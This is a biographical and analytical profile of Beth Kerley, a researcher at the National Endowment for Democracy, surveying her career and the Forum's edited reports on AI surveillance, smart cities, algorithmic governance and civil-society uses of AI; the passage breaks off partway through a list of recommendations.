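# Beth Kerley: from the Journal of Democracy to technology research at the National Endowment for Democracy

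## Education, editorial work and the post at the National Endowment for Democracy

Beth Kerley is a historian by training who studies how digital technology affects democracy. She is a senior program officer at the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), a research centre in Washington, and was previously an editor at the Journal of Democracy. Both institutions developed within the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which helps explain her move from one to the other.

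NED is a private US nonprofit that gives grants to groups working for democracy abroad. By its own count, it makes more than 1,900 grants a year in over 90 countries. In a 1982 speech to the British Parliament, President Ronald Reagan pledged to foster a free press, unions, political parties and universities. NED was founded in November 1983, and Owen Kirby's *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?* (2026) treats it as the embodiment of that pledge. Although NED is private, Congress appropriates 95 percent of its money, according to its *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions*. Losing access to that money brought most of NED's work to a halt in early 2025.

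The Forum, which dates from the mid-1990s, is the part of NED that publishes research, runs events and hosts visiting fellows. In 2017 Congress directed NED to tackle emerging challenges to democracy. The Forum lists new technology among the subjects it has worked on since then, along with censorship, kleptocracy (rule by officials who steal) and the influence of authoritarian states abroad. Kerley works on the technology part.

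The Journal of Democracy, a quarterly on democracy and its opponents, first appeared in 1990, before the Forum existed. It describes itself as a scholarly publication for the general reader. Johns Hopkins University Press publishes it, but NED owned it until 2026, and the *2009 NED Annual Report* presents it in the chapter on the Forum. Marc Plattner, who founded the Journal with the political scientist Larry Diamond, was also NED's vice president for research and studies until 2016 and a co-chair of the Forum's Research Council, according to NED's *Marc Plattner*. An editor who went from the Journal to the Forum was therefore moving between two closely connected operations, probably without changing employer. Kerley was not the only one to do so. Zerxes Spencer, who directs NED's fellowship programmes, was once an associate editor of the Journal.

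### Georgetown, Harvard and a probable thesis

Kerley has a Bachelor of Science in Foreign Service (an international affairs degree) from Georgetown University and a doctorate in history from Harvard, where she received fellowships for research in Russia and Ukraine. These details come from NED's staff biographies in *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies*, which do not give a year for either degree.

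Kerley probably received the doctorate in 2016. *Elizabeth Kerley*, an entry in a dissertation database from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media at George Mason University, lists a Harvard thesis from that year, *Between Representation and Reform*. The adviser was Serhii Plokhii, a historian of Ukraine. The thesis's subtitle presents human rights as a "soft power problem" for the Soviet Union in its last years and for its successor states. Soft power is a country's ability to get its way through attraction instead of force or payment, so the "problem" is presumably the effect of the Soviet human rights record on that attraction.

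This Elizabeth Kerley is very probably the Beth Kerley of the Forum. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, once hosted an Elizabeth Kerley as a visiting scholar, and the Wilson Center's *Elizabeth Kerley* identifies her as a doctoral candidate in Harvard's history department with a project of the same title as the thesis. In January 2016 a "Beth Kerley, Harvard University" appeared on the programme of the American Historical Association's meeting in Atlanta, with a paper on much the same subject and period. It would be an odd coincidence if Harvard had two Kerleys working on the same part of Soviet history in the same year. The identification is not certain, because NED's biography of Beth Kerley does not mention the thesis. Plokhii gave the Forum's annual Lipset Lecture in December 2024, which is consistent with the identification but does not prove it.

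In her Atlanta paper, *Subversive Activities*, Kerley (2016) used Soviet archives, memoirs and the press to examine how international human rights groups affected the diplomats, scholars and participants in officially sponsored "public diplomacy" who belonged to the Soviet establishment. In the late 1970s these people openly vilified the foreign groups. Under Mikhail Gorbachev they began a calculated engagement with the groups, much of it through a public commission on human rights led by Fyodor Burlatsky. By 1991, when Moscow hosted a session of the international Conference on the Human Dimension, Soviet attitudes to non-governmental organisations as partners in such talks had changed.

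To explain the shift, Kerley proposed that a constant motive, worry about the country's image, had produced opposite policies. It first led officials to try to "unmask" the human rights groups and later, in a different political climate at home, gave those groups a way in. She did not argue that officials had come to trust their critics. Party directives still showed suspicion of Amnesty International and the International Helsinki Federation, the groups that had criticized the Soviet government most harshly, and the party still wanted to control what people heard about its record.

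Any link between this and her later work on governments that watch their citizens is a guess, because NED's biography of her does not make the connection and there is no statement from her about it.

### The Journal and the Hudson Institute

According to NED's biography, Kerley previously worked on the editorial staff of the Journal of Democracy and at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Tech Policy Press, in its contributor note *Beth Kerley*, describes her as a former "associate and online editor" of the journal.

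Neither biography gives dates for her work at the Journal or at Hudson, or makes clear which job came first or whether either overlapped with her doctorate. NED does not describe what she did at Hudson. Neither biography credits her with a particular article or issue at the Journal. This is not surprising, since editors at a quarterly mostly work on other people's essays, but it means that outsiders cannot judge her work there as they can judge the Forum's reports.

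### From program officer to senior program officer

Her starting date at the Forum is missing as well. She was a program officer there by 20 October 2022, when NED's podcast *Power 3.0* released an episode she cohosted with Christopher Walker, then NED's vice president for studies and analysis. They spoke with Vidushi Marda of the free-expression group Article 19 about AI surveillance, meaning the use of AI to identify, follow or assess people, for example by facial recognition in street cameras. NED cited the conversation the next spring in *Summit for Democracy Leveraging Technology* (2023).

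She had the same title in the October 2023 report *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, which also listed her as responsible for the Forum's portfolio on emerging technologies. A month later, the Forum's newsletter listed her as a senior program officer. She was therefore promoted around the autumn of 2023, or perhaps a little earlier if her biography in the report was already out of date when it was published.

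NED's *Emerging Technologies and Democracy* lists Kerley as a senior program officer responsible only for technology. By 2026 she was managing research and events on both the risks and opportunities of new technology and the defence of "democracy's fundamental freedoms". NED does not say when it added the second subject.

Kerley's job seems closer to commissioning and editing texts and running seminars than to reading grant applications, the main work of program officers at many foundations. The work usually starts with a workshop, often a closed one, where specialists and activists share what they know. The workshop leads to a text, which the Forum then promotes with a public event, a podcast or a shorter article.

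One such sequence began in May 2023, when the Forum held a workshop in Buenos Aires on AI governance (the laws, rules, institutions and habits that decide how AI is built, bought and used) and what civil society organisations (groups outside government and business) could do about it. Kerley turned the participants' contributions into the October report, then shortened it into a lead article for the newsletter *Digital Directions* (Kerley 2023).

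Another began in April 2024 with a closed-door meeting on digital repression, which the Forum organised with two Stanford partners, the Global Digital Policy Incubator and the Hoover Institution's project on China's global influence. The Forum published a piece on it that September. After a private workshop with the same partners, Walker and Kerley recorded an episode of *Power 3.0* with Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council and Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations. They discussed how governments in China and Venezuela use digital identity systems and the data they collect to reward people for behaving as the regime wants. Weber later wrote *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*. The Forum published it in February 2025, and Tech Policy Press lists it in the series that Kerley edits and contributes to.

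Kerley has also done smaller editorial work. In December 2024, for example, she and her colleague Maya Recanati edited a set of short answers on how governments use cybercrime laws against their critics, according to the Forum's publications list.

*Digital Directions* itself came out every two months. It covered digital technology, the reliability of public information, and democracy, and it was mostly a reading service for people in the field. In the issue of November 2023, after Kerley's lead article, readers found an invitation to a report launch and then short summaries of other people's work, among them:

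- a handbook by the group Pollicy on an "Afro-feminist" approach to governing AI in Africa
- an experiment by the news site Rappler, which used an AI-moderated chat room to consult people on AI policy and found that participants generally preferred a human moderator
- Coda Story's reporting on a Kazakh city with Chinese surveillance equipment
- an account of faked audio clips of a party leader before Slovakia's election that September

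Kerley worked only as an editor on the newsletter's December 2024 issue, alongside Adam Fivenson. Recanati and Nick Nunez wrote the issue, which is the latest in the Forum's list of posts. The Forum now publishes its short analysis on a Substack, *Democracy's Horizons*, edited by another colleague, James Storen.

### The funding freeze

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a halt to foreign assistance pending a review. NED held that the order did not affect most of its budget, because Congress appropriates that money directly and it does not count as foreign assistance. The money stopped anyway, and by mid-February NED could not get into its accounts at the Treasury, where Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had placed staff. NED had also suspended grants to about 1,800 partners in more than 100 countries, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The Treasury did not answer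 NPR's request for comment. On 25 February NED put the number of partners at nearly 2,000 and announced that it had furloughed most of its staff. This was the first time it had failed to meet its obligations.

The Forum had published Weber's report on 11 February and launched it at an event two days later. On 27 February it told its readers in a letter that it would suspend its activities from 1 March because it could not access the funds. Neither that letter nor NED's statement names the furloughed staff, so they don't show whether Kerley was one of them.

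NED sued the federal government. On 11 August 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee on the federal court in Washington, granted it a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still running. Friedrich found that the government had probably broken the law. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the government had withheld as much as $95 million of the $315 million Congress had allotted, without giving sufficient reasons. FindLaw's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America* reproduces the opinion.

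The government appealed the ruling, then asked the appeals court to put the appeal on hold, and the court agreed in January 2026. By then the dispute had shifted to NED's 2026 funds. Friedrich ordered regular reports on the government's progress in releasing them, and on 8 March she allowed NED to add a complaint that the government was still withholding them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*.

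The Forum was posting again by 10 July 2025, when it published an article on Chinese censorship and a farewell to Walker, who had left at the end of June. A week later NED held a discussion of how China uses large language models for repression. In September the Forum brought together activists from Iran, Nicaragua and Tibet to discuss evading censorship, an event that NED describes in *Breaking Through*.

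Reports resumed a full year after posts and events did. The Forum's publications list has nothing for the seventeen months between Weber's report and *Testing the Limits*, a July 2026 report on Chinese and Russian influence abroad. Kerley is not one of its five authors. The freeze explains the start of the gap but not, by itself, the extra year, and NED has given no reason for it in the letter, the lists or the event notices.

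### A new owner for the Journal and a series on freedoms

On 15 May 2026 the Journal of Democracy, where Kerley used to work, became a partner of Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). The centre now supports the production of the quarterly and its online articles, according to its announcement, *New Partnership Brings Journal of Democracy to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development*. Diamond, the Journal's other founder, is a senior fellow there. The move ended NED's ownership, according to *William J. Dobson*, the centre's page on the Journal's co-editor, so an editor who followed Kerley's path today would have to change employers. Johns Hopkins remains the publisher, and the editors keep sole control over what they print.

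Work from the newer half of her brief first appeared on 10 September 2026, when the Forum began an essay series, *The Fundamental Freedoms Today* (2026), for the 250th anniversary of American independence. The series is organized around the freedoms in the First Amendment to the US Constitution (religion, speech, the press, peaceful assembly and the right to petition the government) and is about what they mean to people under repressive governments now. On the first day, the Forum published an essay by Knox Thames on coercion in matters of faith and one by Jacob Mchangama on laws that brand critics and civil society groups as "foreign agents" or "extremists".

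Shanthi Kalathil's later essay on the freedom of petition is the one closest to Kerley's older subject. Kalathil argues that as governments move their services online, authoritarian ones offer citizens convenience while denying them a voice. Democracies could compete by building systems through which people can complain and get redress.

At the start of December the series had no essay on the press or on assembly. The series clearly falls within the area Kerley manages, so she may well have commissioned or edited it, but the Forum credits no editor and does not name her. The Forum was still inviting readers to a launch event that month, and as of 4 December NED's news list had no report that the event had taken place.

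## Edited studies of surveillance, smart cities and digital government

Most of Kerley's publications are edited collections of other people's research. Three that she edited between June 2022 and March 2023 form a series, "Making Tech Transparent", which grew out of the Forum's workshops and covers how governments buy and use new technology. Outside authors wrote the case studies, often about events they had taken part in. An activist described his own campaign in Belgrade, and the head of an Armenian agency described her agency's software. The cases therefore contain a lot of inside detail, but several authors had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

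Kerley's contribution varies across the three collections. For the first, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) by Feldstein, Ferreyra and Krivokapić, she edited the essays and signed a short editor's note introducing the authors and the series. She contributed much more to the second, *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (2022) by Kerley, Kasenally and colleagues, writing its eight-page opening essay. The third, *The Digitalization of Democracy* (2023) by Izdebski, Turashvili and Harutyunyan, opens with an unsigned "Editor's Overview", which is presumably hers, since she is the only editor.

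### Belgrade's cameras

The first collection is about how to protect democratic principles when AI lets governments gather and combine far more data on their citizens. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote the lead essay. His index of AI surveillance covers facial recognition, sensor networks in "smart" or "safe" cities, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. In the Spanish edition, *La lucha global ante la vigilancia con IA* (2022), he counts 97 countries with at least some of these tools. The research project V-Dem classes 52 of them as democracies. The count does not measure how police in these countries use the technology.

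Feldstein worries most about "swing states", which mix democracy and autocracy. Courts and watchdogs there are often too weak to restrain the police, but campaigners can still object. The collection mainly recommends that governments replace general principles on AI with specific rules and oversight bodies, and let civil society groups help write the rules instead of asking for their comments at the end.

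Serbia is one of these in-between countries. In early 2019 its interior minister and police director announced that they would install 1,000 Huawei cameras in Belgrade, with software to recognise faces and licence plates. They did not disclose the price, the technical scope or any safeguards. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, filed freedom of information requests, but the authorities denied many of them. *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*, by the foundation's director, Danilo Krivokapić (2022), describes how the group worked out the details of the deal anyway.

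Serbia and China signed an undisclosed agreement on economic and technical cooperation in 2009, and agreements with Huawei followed in 2014 and 2017. Huawei inadvertently disclosed much of the remaining information in a case study on its website, which described the cameras, the upgrade of the ministry's command and data centre, and the timeline of the company's deals with the ministry. The page was gone a day after SHARE publicised it, but an archived copy survives.

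SHARE then asked the public to help find the cameras. Volunteers produced a map that was very different from the modest list the police had issued. The group also put stickers on camera poles with codes linking to its website, and its public fundraiser passed its first goal in less than a week. SHARE and two other Serbian organisations analysed the ministry's assessment of the system's effect on human rights. They concluded that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements and called for an immediate halt, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*.

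In late summer 2021 SHARE noticed that a little-publicised consultation on a new police law was about to close. The bill would have created a legal basis for mass biometric surveillance (tracking people by their faces or other bodily features). Members of the European Parliament and international rights groups objected, and the government withdrew the bill within two days. It later tried again, but Prime Minister Ana Brnabić withdrew the bill and promised a proper consultation, as Global Voices reported in *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023).

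The cameras stayed in place. Krivokapić told SEE Check, in the undated *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*, that more than a thousand were recording at 600 locations, but that the police had not acquired facial recognition software. The campaign was probably not the only reason they hadn't, since the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* also credits a legal opinion from Serbia's data protection commissioner. The activists won a valuable delay, but a future government would already have the cameras.

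### Mauritius and the Brazilian cities

The smart cities collection examines how local democracy is affected when cities use sensors and AI to run services. Kerley's essay first discusses the technology's sellers, particularly Chinese ones, then secret contracts and mass surveillance. She thinks the danger grows when officials combine data from different sources. One of her examples, from the researcher Samantha Hoffman, is a smart electricity meter that makes bills more accurate but can also alert police to an "illegal" gathering.

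Kerley argues that the problem is not purely Chinese, and that officials in democracies are also tempted to pick a goal such as efficiency and buy technology for it without debating that goal with residents. The two case studies allow a rough test of her view, because Mauritius bought from Huawei and the Brazilian cities bought mostly from Brazilian companies.

Roukaya Kasenally of the University of Mauritius describes two projects in Mauritius that drew very different reactions. In April 2021 the communications regulator proposed routing social media traffic through a government server, which would decrypt and archive it. More than 1,500 submissions came in, international groups joined the protest and the government shelved the plan. The Safe City project drew far less protest. Huawei had made an unsolicited bid in early 2015, and the government launched the system in December 2019. It involves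 4,000 cameras with face and licence plate recognition, of which 2,760 were working in 2022. The project cost $455 million, which Mauritius borrowed from the Export-Import Bank of China.

Officials waived competitive bidding to choose Mauritius Telecom as operator, and confidentiality clauses hide the contracts. The country has a strong data protection law, but the prime minister can override it on national security grounds. Kasenally fears that the government will use the cameras against opponents, but she does not document a case. Members of parliament told her that when they asked the police for footage of crimes, the police said that the cameras were not working or that they had no access to the images. It is unclear from her account whether this was a cover-up or just a bad system.

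Brazil, by contrast, has admirable rules on paper. More than 200 civil society participants contributed to its Charter for Smart Cities, which makes 163 recommendations on matters from inequality to privacy. But Bárbara Simão and Blenda Santos, of the research centre InternetLab, found that practice was much worse. Authorities did not answer several of their requests for information, contracts often had no specific provisions on the use of personal data, and almost no authority reported assessing the effects on data protection or human rights. In São Paulo, campaigners and the public defender's office went to court in 2022 and stopped the subway from collecting passengers' biometric data.

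Simão and Santos advise cities to follow technical and human rights standards, prefer non-proprietary software to avoid depending on one supplier, and work with universities and community groups as well as companies. They found similar secrecy with Brazilian and foreign suppliers, which supports Kerley's point that replacing Huawei would not be enough. Chinese suppliers do bring additional risks, such as Chinese loans and Beijing's possible access to the data.

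### Polish judges and Armenian officials

*The Digitalization of Democracy* examines how citizens can hold officials to account when software does part of the officials' work. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation in Warsaw, describes an algorithm that assigned judges to court cases in Poland. The justice ministry built it and kept it secret, while other reforms were giving politicians more control over the courts. The assignments were supposed to be random, but the system distributed work unevenly and favoured judges whose positions the minister had filled directly or indirectly.

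An organisation for which Izdebski then worked sued for access to the algorithm and won. The court held that the algorithm expressed an official procedure and was therefore public information. Another group won a case over the source code, but the ministry had still not released it when Izdebski wrote, so outsiders could not check whether the draw was random. In North Macedonia, an audit found that officials had handpicked judges in hundreds of cases while pretending that a computer had chosen them.

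Software can also do harm when nobody intends it. Izdebski cites the Austrian employment service, whose algorithm gave women lower scores than men with otherwise identical characteristics. Teona Turashvili, who studied the Georgian government's use of AI, found that officials often lacked even the basic concepts needed to oversee it. The collection concludes that software can't repair distrust of a government and needs continual inspection by independent people.

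Armenia is the hopeful case, because the state uses the technology to check its own officials. About 7,000 officials, and the people who live with them, must declare their assets, which produces some 35,000 declarations a year. The old system stored these as PDFs, and watchdogs could check only a tiny fraction. *Leveraging AI to Counter Corruption in Armenia* (2023), by Haykuhi Harutyunyan, who chaired the country's Corruption Prevention Commission, describes a new platform that compares each declaration with earlier ones and with other state databases. If the platform finds a discrepancy, it flags it and analyses the official's assets more fully, and the commission then opens a legal inquiry. Journalists can search the public data with their own software.

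The platform went live on 1 February 2023 with World Bank money, according to Synergy (2023), the company that developed it. Harutyunyan's commission meant to begin with fixed indicators of corruption and, after a trial period, add an AI system that would learn new ones from the data. Because the AI was still only a plan, her essay can't show that AI catches corrupt officials. The essay shows how hard it is to build such a tool where people distrust the state. Local companies expected the contest to be rigged, so none of them answered the first call for bids.

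Her commission also decided to keep the risk-flagging algorithm private, citing European data protection rules. This decision is in some tension with the Polish ruling. Secrecy may have a good practical purpose, since officials who know the indicators can evade them, but Harutyunyan does not mention this or explain why data protection would require secrecy.

### Weber's four technologies

Kerley's role in the fourth publication, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, is less clear. Valentin Weber is its only named author, and she signed no part of it. At a discussion of the report on 28 April 2025, Larry Diamond said that Kerley, the series editor, had "helped to conceptualize" it, according to the transcript of the Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025). The event took place nearly two months after the Forum suspended its activities,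 so Kerley was still representing NED in public during the funding freeze.

As moderator, Kerley mostly asked questions. She began by asking Weber why it made sense to see "these very different technologies" as parts of "the same political project". After he answered, she described existing cameras as a foundation that the new tools could build on, with AI integrating the data. This resembles her worry about combined data in the smart cities essay.

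Weber's own answer is that China's Communist Party treats data as a means of government. The report examines how four technologies could help it get more data or make better use of what it has:

- **AI surveillance** makes sense of data in bulk. "City brains" combine traffic cameras, energy meters and city records, and advise police on where to send officers. In Hangzhou the system clears the road for emergency vehicles, including police cars, so protests have less time to grow. Language models can also detect anger in online posts that contain no banned words.
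- **Brain-reading devices and virtual reality headsets** produce new data, such as brain waves and pupil dilation, from which police might infer what a person feels. A researcher at a Chinese police university has considered using brainwave monitors in interrogations. Weber concedes that current devices worn outside the skull are very inaccurate.
- **Quantum computers** could break much of today's encryption, perhaps in the early 2030s. Some governments are probably storing encrypted messages now in order to read them then.
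- **A central bank's digital currency** lets the state see payments directly and block them. China ties each account to a phone number. Most Chinese consumers still prefer the private apps Alipay and WeChat Pay, whose data the authorities could already obtain.

AI surveillance is the only one of the four that is already a major instrument of control. Weber's case on the others is largely a forecast, although he is fairly open about that. He makes seven recommendations to democratic governments and civil society:

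1. Track the spread of Chinese surveillance technology on one regularly updated platform.
2. Write rules for data from brain devices and headsets, and ban police in democracies from using it in real time.
3. Keep AI systems transparent, limit the combining of data and give people ways to challenge how others use it.
4. Support technology that protects privacy, such as a digital euro that works offline like cash.
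5. Slow China's progress towards code-breaking quantum computers, and refuse to build secret access into new encryption.
6. Move civil society groups to quantum-resistant encryption quickly.
7. Take a larger part in the international bodies that set technical standards.

The list leans towards building alternatives because Weber thinks that stopping the spread of non-military technology is close to impossible.

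### Does the technology keep autocrats in power?

All four publications rest to some degree on the idea that surveillance technology strengthens autocrats and spreads through exports. There is good evidence that it spreads through exports. Chinese AI surveillance is in more than eighty countries, according to Weber. He also relies on *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. They found that China exports these systems disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that such governments are more likely to import them during domestic unrest. This is compatible with Feldstein's finding that slightly more democracies than autocracies have AI surveillance, because his index counts systems from any country.

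The Beraja finding is weaker evidence that the equipment works. A government facing protests may buy cameras and arrest its opponents in the same year without the cameras making much difference to the arrests. Kerley quotes earlier research by Feldstein that found a strong link between cuts in political freedom and later abuse of surveillance technology. She suggests that each could worsen the other, but Feldstein's finding supports only the idea that cuts in freedom lead to abuse of the technology.

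In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that China's system was too expensive for most regimes, which would prefer a cheaper Russian model of repressive laws and intimidation. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have been able to afford it, with the help of Chinese subsidies, loans and free trials. He seems right about the cost, but repressive laws remain a popular tool. They are the subject of the December 2024 cybercrime collection that Kerley edited with Maya Recanati.

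The political scientist Minxin Pei has a better objection. He argues that China's surveillance depends mainly on an organisation of informers, police and security forces that other countries can't easily copy. Weber responds that China is not unusual in this respect. East Germany had one agent for every 6.5 people, counting informers and part-time spies, while China a decade ago had about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people. But the Chinese figure leaves out informers, who are a large part of Pei's argument, so the comparison does little to refute him.

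Weber is more persuasive when he says an importing government need not match China to frighten people off the streets. Huawei engineers in Zambia, for instance, helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones. That is a serious abuse, but it involved skilled people breaking into particular phones, so it is weak evidence about AI that watches a whole population. Weber himself notes that some governments with vast surveillance systems store the data and use it "haphazardly and inefficiently" against individuals.

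AI might even harm the autocrats who rely on it, according to an argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace that Kerley's smart cities essay quotes at length. They argue that a leader's ideology shapes what the system looks for and how it interprets the results, so the data confirm his prejudices. He then makes worse policy, and resentment builds unnoticed. Kerley uses this to argue that data can't replace public debate. Weber mentions the idea only in a footnote, and his main reply is that rulers will find the technology tempting whether or not it works. That's plausible, and it is enough to justify worrying about people's rights, since a badly informed police force can still arrest the wrong person, but it doesn't show that the technology makes a regime last longer.

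## Two texts on AI and democracy

Two of the Forum's publications on AI list Kerley as author: a 2023 report on how democracies should govern AI and a 2024 essay on how activists might use it. Both grew out of workshops, so it is harder than usual to tell what Kerley herself thinks.

### The Buenos Aires report

The fact-checking organisation Chequeado hosted a private meeting of about forty people in Buenos Aires on 11 and 12 May 2023. Most worked in Latin America. They came mainly from digital rights and open data groups, along with academics and a few people from companies. Kerley's *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI* (2023) condenses their discussions into 28 pages.

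Only Kerley's name is on the cover, but the last page lists her as editor and, like the opening note, attributes the ideas to the participants. The note adds that the points do not necessarily reflect a consensus and are not official positions of the Forum or NED, so a given sentence may express the view of most participants or of only one.

Kerley's signed essay in Persuasion, *AI: Democracy's Ally or Enemy?*, appeared soon afterwards and helps to separate her views from the participants'. In it she made many of the report's points in her own voice, including nearly all of the main argument below. She left out the participants' complaints about journalists and funders, and that several of them wanted binding law instead of voluntary guidelines. It is fair to treat what she kept as her own opinion, but the essay was short, so she did not necessarily disagree with what she left out.

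Both versions say that people and institutions, not software, must answer for what AI does. Krzysztof Izdebski, who wrote about the Polish judges' algorithm, put this most bluntly at the workshop when he rejected the notion of "responsible or ethical AI" because only the people who create and use a program can be responsible. The practical advice is to find out who sold a system, who bought it and what they wanted, as the activists in Belgrade did with the Huawei cameras. This is also a good reply to officials who use a model's complexity to avoid responsibility. Even if nobody can explain how the model reached a result, outsiders can examine the contract, the data and the effects on people.

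Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to a ministry. Kerley acknowledges the problem but doesn't suggest how to divide responsibility among the three.

Privacy law mostly protects information that identifies a person, such as a name, but AI can work out who someone is from other data, such as anonymised location records. It can also infer personal traits from the way an anonymous author writes, which is dangerous for dissidents. Consent is only a partial defence, since a company can use data that some people willingly shared to draw conclusions about others who didn't share any.

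The public can't easily object to any of this. Companies pay more for specialists and keep much of the relevant information to themselves, so officials often know less than the vendors they are supposed to supervise. Some decisions are made in settings that traditionally exclude civil society, such as trade negotiations. Some civil society groups have become reluctant to help companies assess new systems, because developers used their involvement to look legitimate and then ignored their advice.

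The report proposes using existing law and creating new institutions. Campaigners can already use privacy law, access to information rules and the courts, as they did against facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Governments could add independent audits and public records of the harm that algorithms do.

Kerley does not rank these proposals or estimate their cost, which fits her aim of surveying participants' views. But a group with three employees can't sue a ministry, audit software, train officials and attend UN meetings in the same year, and the report gives such groups little help in choosing, apart from advising them to share the work.

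### Two trade-offs

Kerley is more willing than many campaigners to admit that democratic values can conflict. She gives two main examples, and she repeated both in Persuasion.

The first is about how much data to collect. Privacy is safest when a system holds only the data it needs, but testing for bias may require more. To check whether its software rejects Roma applicants unusually often, an office has to know which applicants are Roma, and a list of them could do great harm if misused. The closest the report comes to an answer is the "sandbox", a contained trial in which an office can test a dataset and drop it if privacy proves too hard to protect. But officials may choose communities for these trials without the communities' meaningful consent.

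The other conflict is between closed and open models. A closed model stays under its developer's control, which concentrates power in a few large companies and makes their work hard to inspect. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open model, including people who want to produce hate speech. Small developers may also have less money to spend on preventing harm. In Persuasion, Kerley added deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) that mislead voters to these risks.

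She does not settle either conflict, and writes that supporters of democracy have "valid disagreements" about AI policy. The answer for data probably depends on who holds it. A list of minority applicants is much less dangerous with an independent auditor than with the police. The dispute over models is harder to resolve this way, because a developer who releases an open model can't choose who gets it.

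### An illustration: the refused benefit

Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim because its software has flagged her as a fraud risk, and the clerk can't tell her why. The report describes most of the ways the safeguards could fail her.

Problems could start when the office buys the software. In an open tender, the office could insist on code that outsiders can audit. But a vendor can get around procurement rules by offering a free trial, and some agencies let companies draft the request for bids. The office may end up with a product that suits the seller better than the claimants.

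Before using the software, the office should carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a review of how the system may affect people's rights. A good assessment would look at claimants with unusual circumstances, because software trained on common patterns tends to misjudge them. But officials may lack the training or money to do the assessment, or may leave it to a company with an interest in the result. If the findings stay private, the developer has little incentive to fix the problems. A single review before launch would also miss refusals that only appear later.

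The woman could then request the contract and the assessment under access to information law. The office might not comply, or might favor the vendor's intellectual property over her request. In Brazil, officials have used data protection law to resist releasing public information. Even with full disclosure, she might not learn the reason for her score, since developers themselves struggle to say why a complex model reached a particular conclusion.

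One workshop participant described an automated management system that had penalised a delivery worker for stopping in an accident. Such penalties are hard to contest when no human is meaningfully involved. An appeal would only help if it reached someone able to overrule the software, and a benefits clerk who sees only a score could do little more than repeat it.

The woman's remaining option would be a lawsuit. Her best argument, which Kerley makes in both texts, would be that a public body that can't explain its decision has violated due process (the right to a fair procedure), whatever tools it used. The report recommends lawsuits but barely covers how they fail, beyond general warnings about loopholes and weak enforcement. If the earlier safeguards had failed, the woman would come to court with very little evidence. She might also win and get nothing, like the Polish campaigners who were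 still waiting for the source code after winning their case.

### Superintelligence and nearer dangers

The workshop's participants thought that public debate swung between treating AI as a ready-made solution and as imminent doom. They criticised journalists for relying on a handful of pioneering researchers, the AI "godfathers". Kerley calls runaway "superintelligent" AI a "distant" danger and observes that campaigners struggle to interest people in dangers that fall between it and immediate injuries such as a wrongful arrest. Her essay in Persuasion mentions long-term risks but not superintelligence.

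This emphasis made sense for several reasons. Many nearer harms are diffuse and hard to see, as when people change their behaviour because they know they are on camera. Stories that cast AI itself as the villain also distract from the people who design and buy it. The participants mostly worked on privacy, public data and government technology, so they talked about the systems they dealt with.

These are reasons to study nearer harms, but they don't show that superintelligence is far away, and the report doesn't argue that it is. There is also little evidence that talk of doom draws attention away from other subjects. The report's own example suggests the opposite, since activists in Argentina used the publicity around the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development to start conversations with technology researchers.

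The word "distant" is now outdated. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The participants' worry about who gets a say still applies, since the laboratories would set the limits among themselves.

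*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), a Journal of Democracy essay, warns of long-term dangers that don't involve superintelligence. One is a concentration of wealth and power that leaves only the façade of democracy, and another is further damage to trustworthy sources of information. The 2023 report largely omits the second danger. Kerley acknowledges in her conclusion that the effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) on public information fell mostly outside the discussion. NED covered them in a separate report by Beatriz Saab, which Dennis McDonald calls well researched in his review, *Manufacturing Deceit*.

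### Putting AI to work for activists

Kerley's second text, "AI for Civil Society: Tilting the Balance", appeared in October 2024, when she was a senior program officer. It opens *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, a collection by Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci, and draws on a December 2023 Forum workshop. While the 2023 report was mostly about restraining other people's AI, here she asks how far democracy's supporters can use AI themselves to compete with autocrats.

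She starts with two cases. Before Belarus's tightly controlled parliamentary elections in February 2024, the exiled opposition put forward a chatbot "candidate", Yas Gaspadar, to mock the lack of choice. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that he could not be arrested. In Kenya that summer, protesters against a tax bill built an AI tool that explained the bill and another, "Corrupt Politicians GPT", that gave information about wrongdoing by politicians. Both are clever uses of cheap technology, but Kerley gives no figures on how many people used the tools or what difference they made.

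She acknowledges that activists have the fewest resources and the hardest job. A few rich companies, mostly in Silicon Valley or China, train the large models. Governments and corporations with privileged access to big datasets are then better placed to build applications on those models. When these institutions use AI to make decisions, citizens can find it impossible to trace the reasoning.

Kerley proposes four questions for organisations thinking about using AI:

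1. **Where does it make sense?** A custom tool for a one-off project may take longer to build than doing the work by hand, and some tasks are too risky for privacy or security.
2. **Which tools fit?** A chatbot is often unnecessary. One participant's organisation found corruption in public procurement with graph algorithms, which analyse the connections between people and companies.
3. **How can the organisation build its skills?** Its own staff know its needs best. University researchers can help but may work too slowly, and companies may want to own the results.
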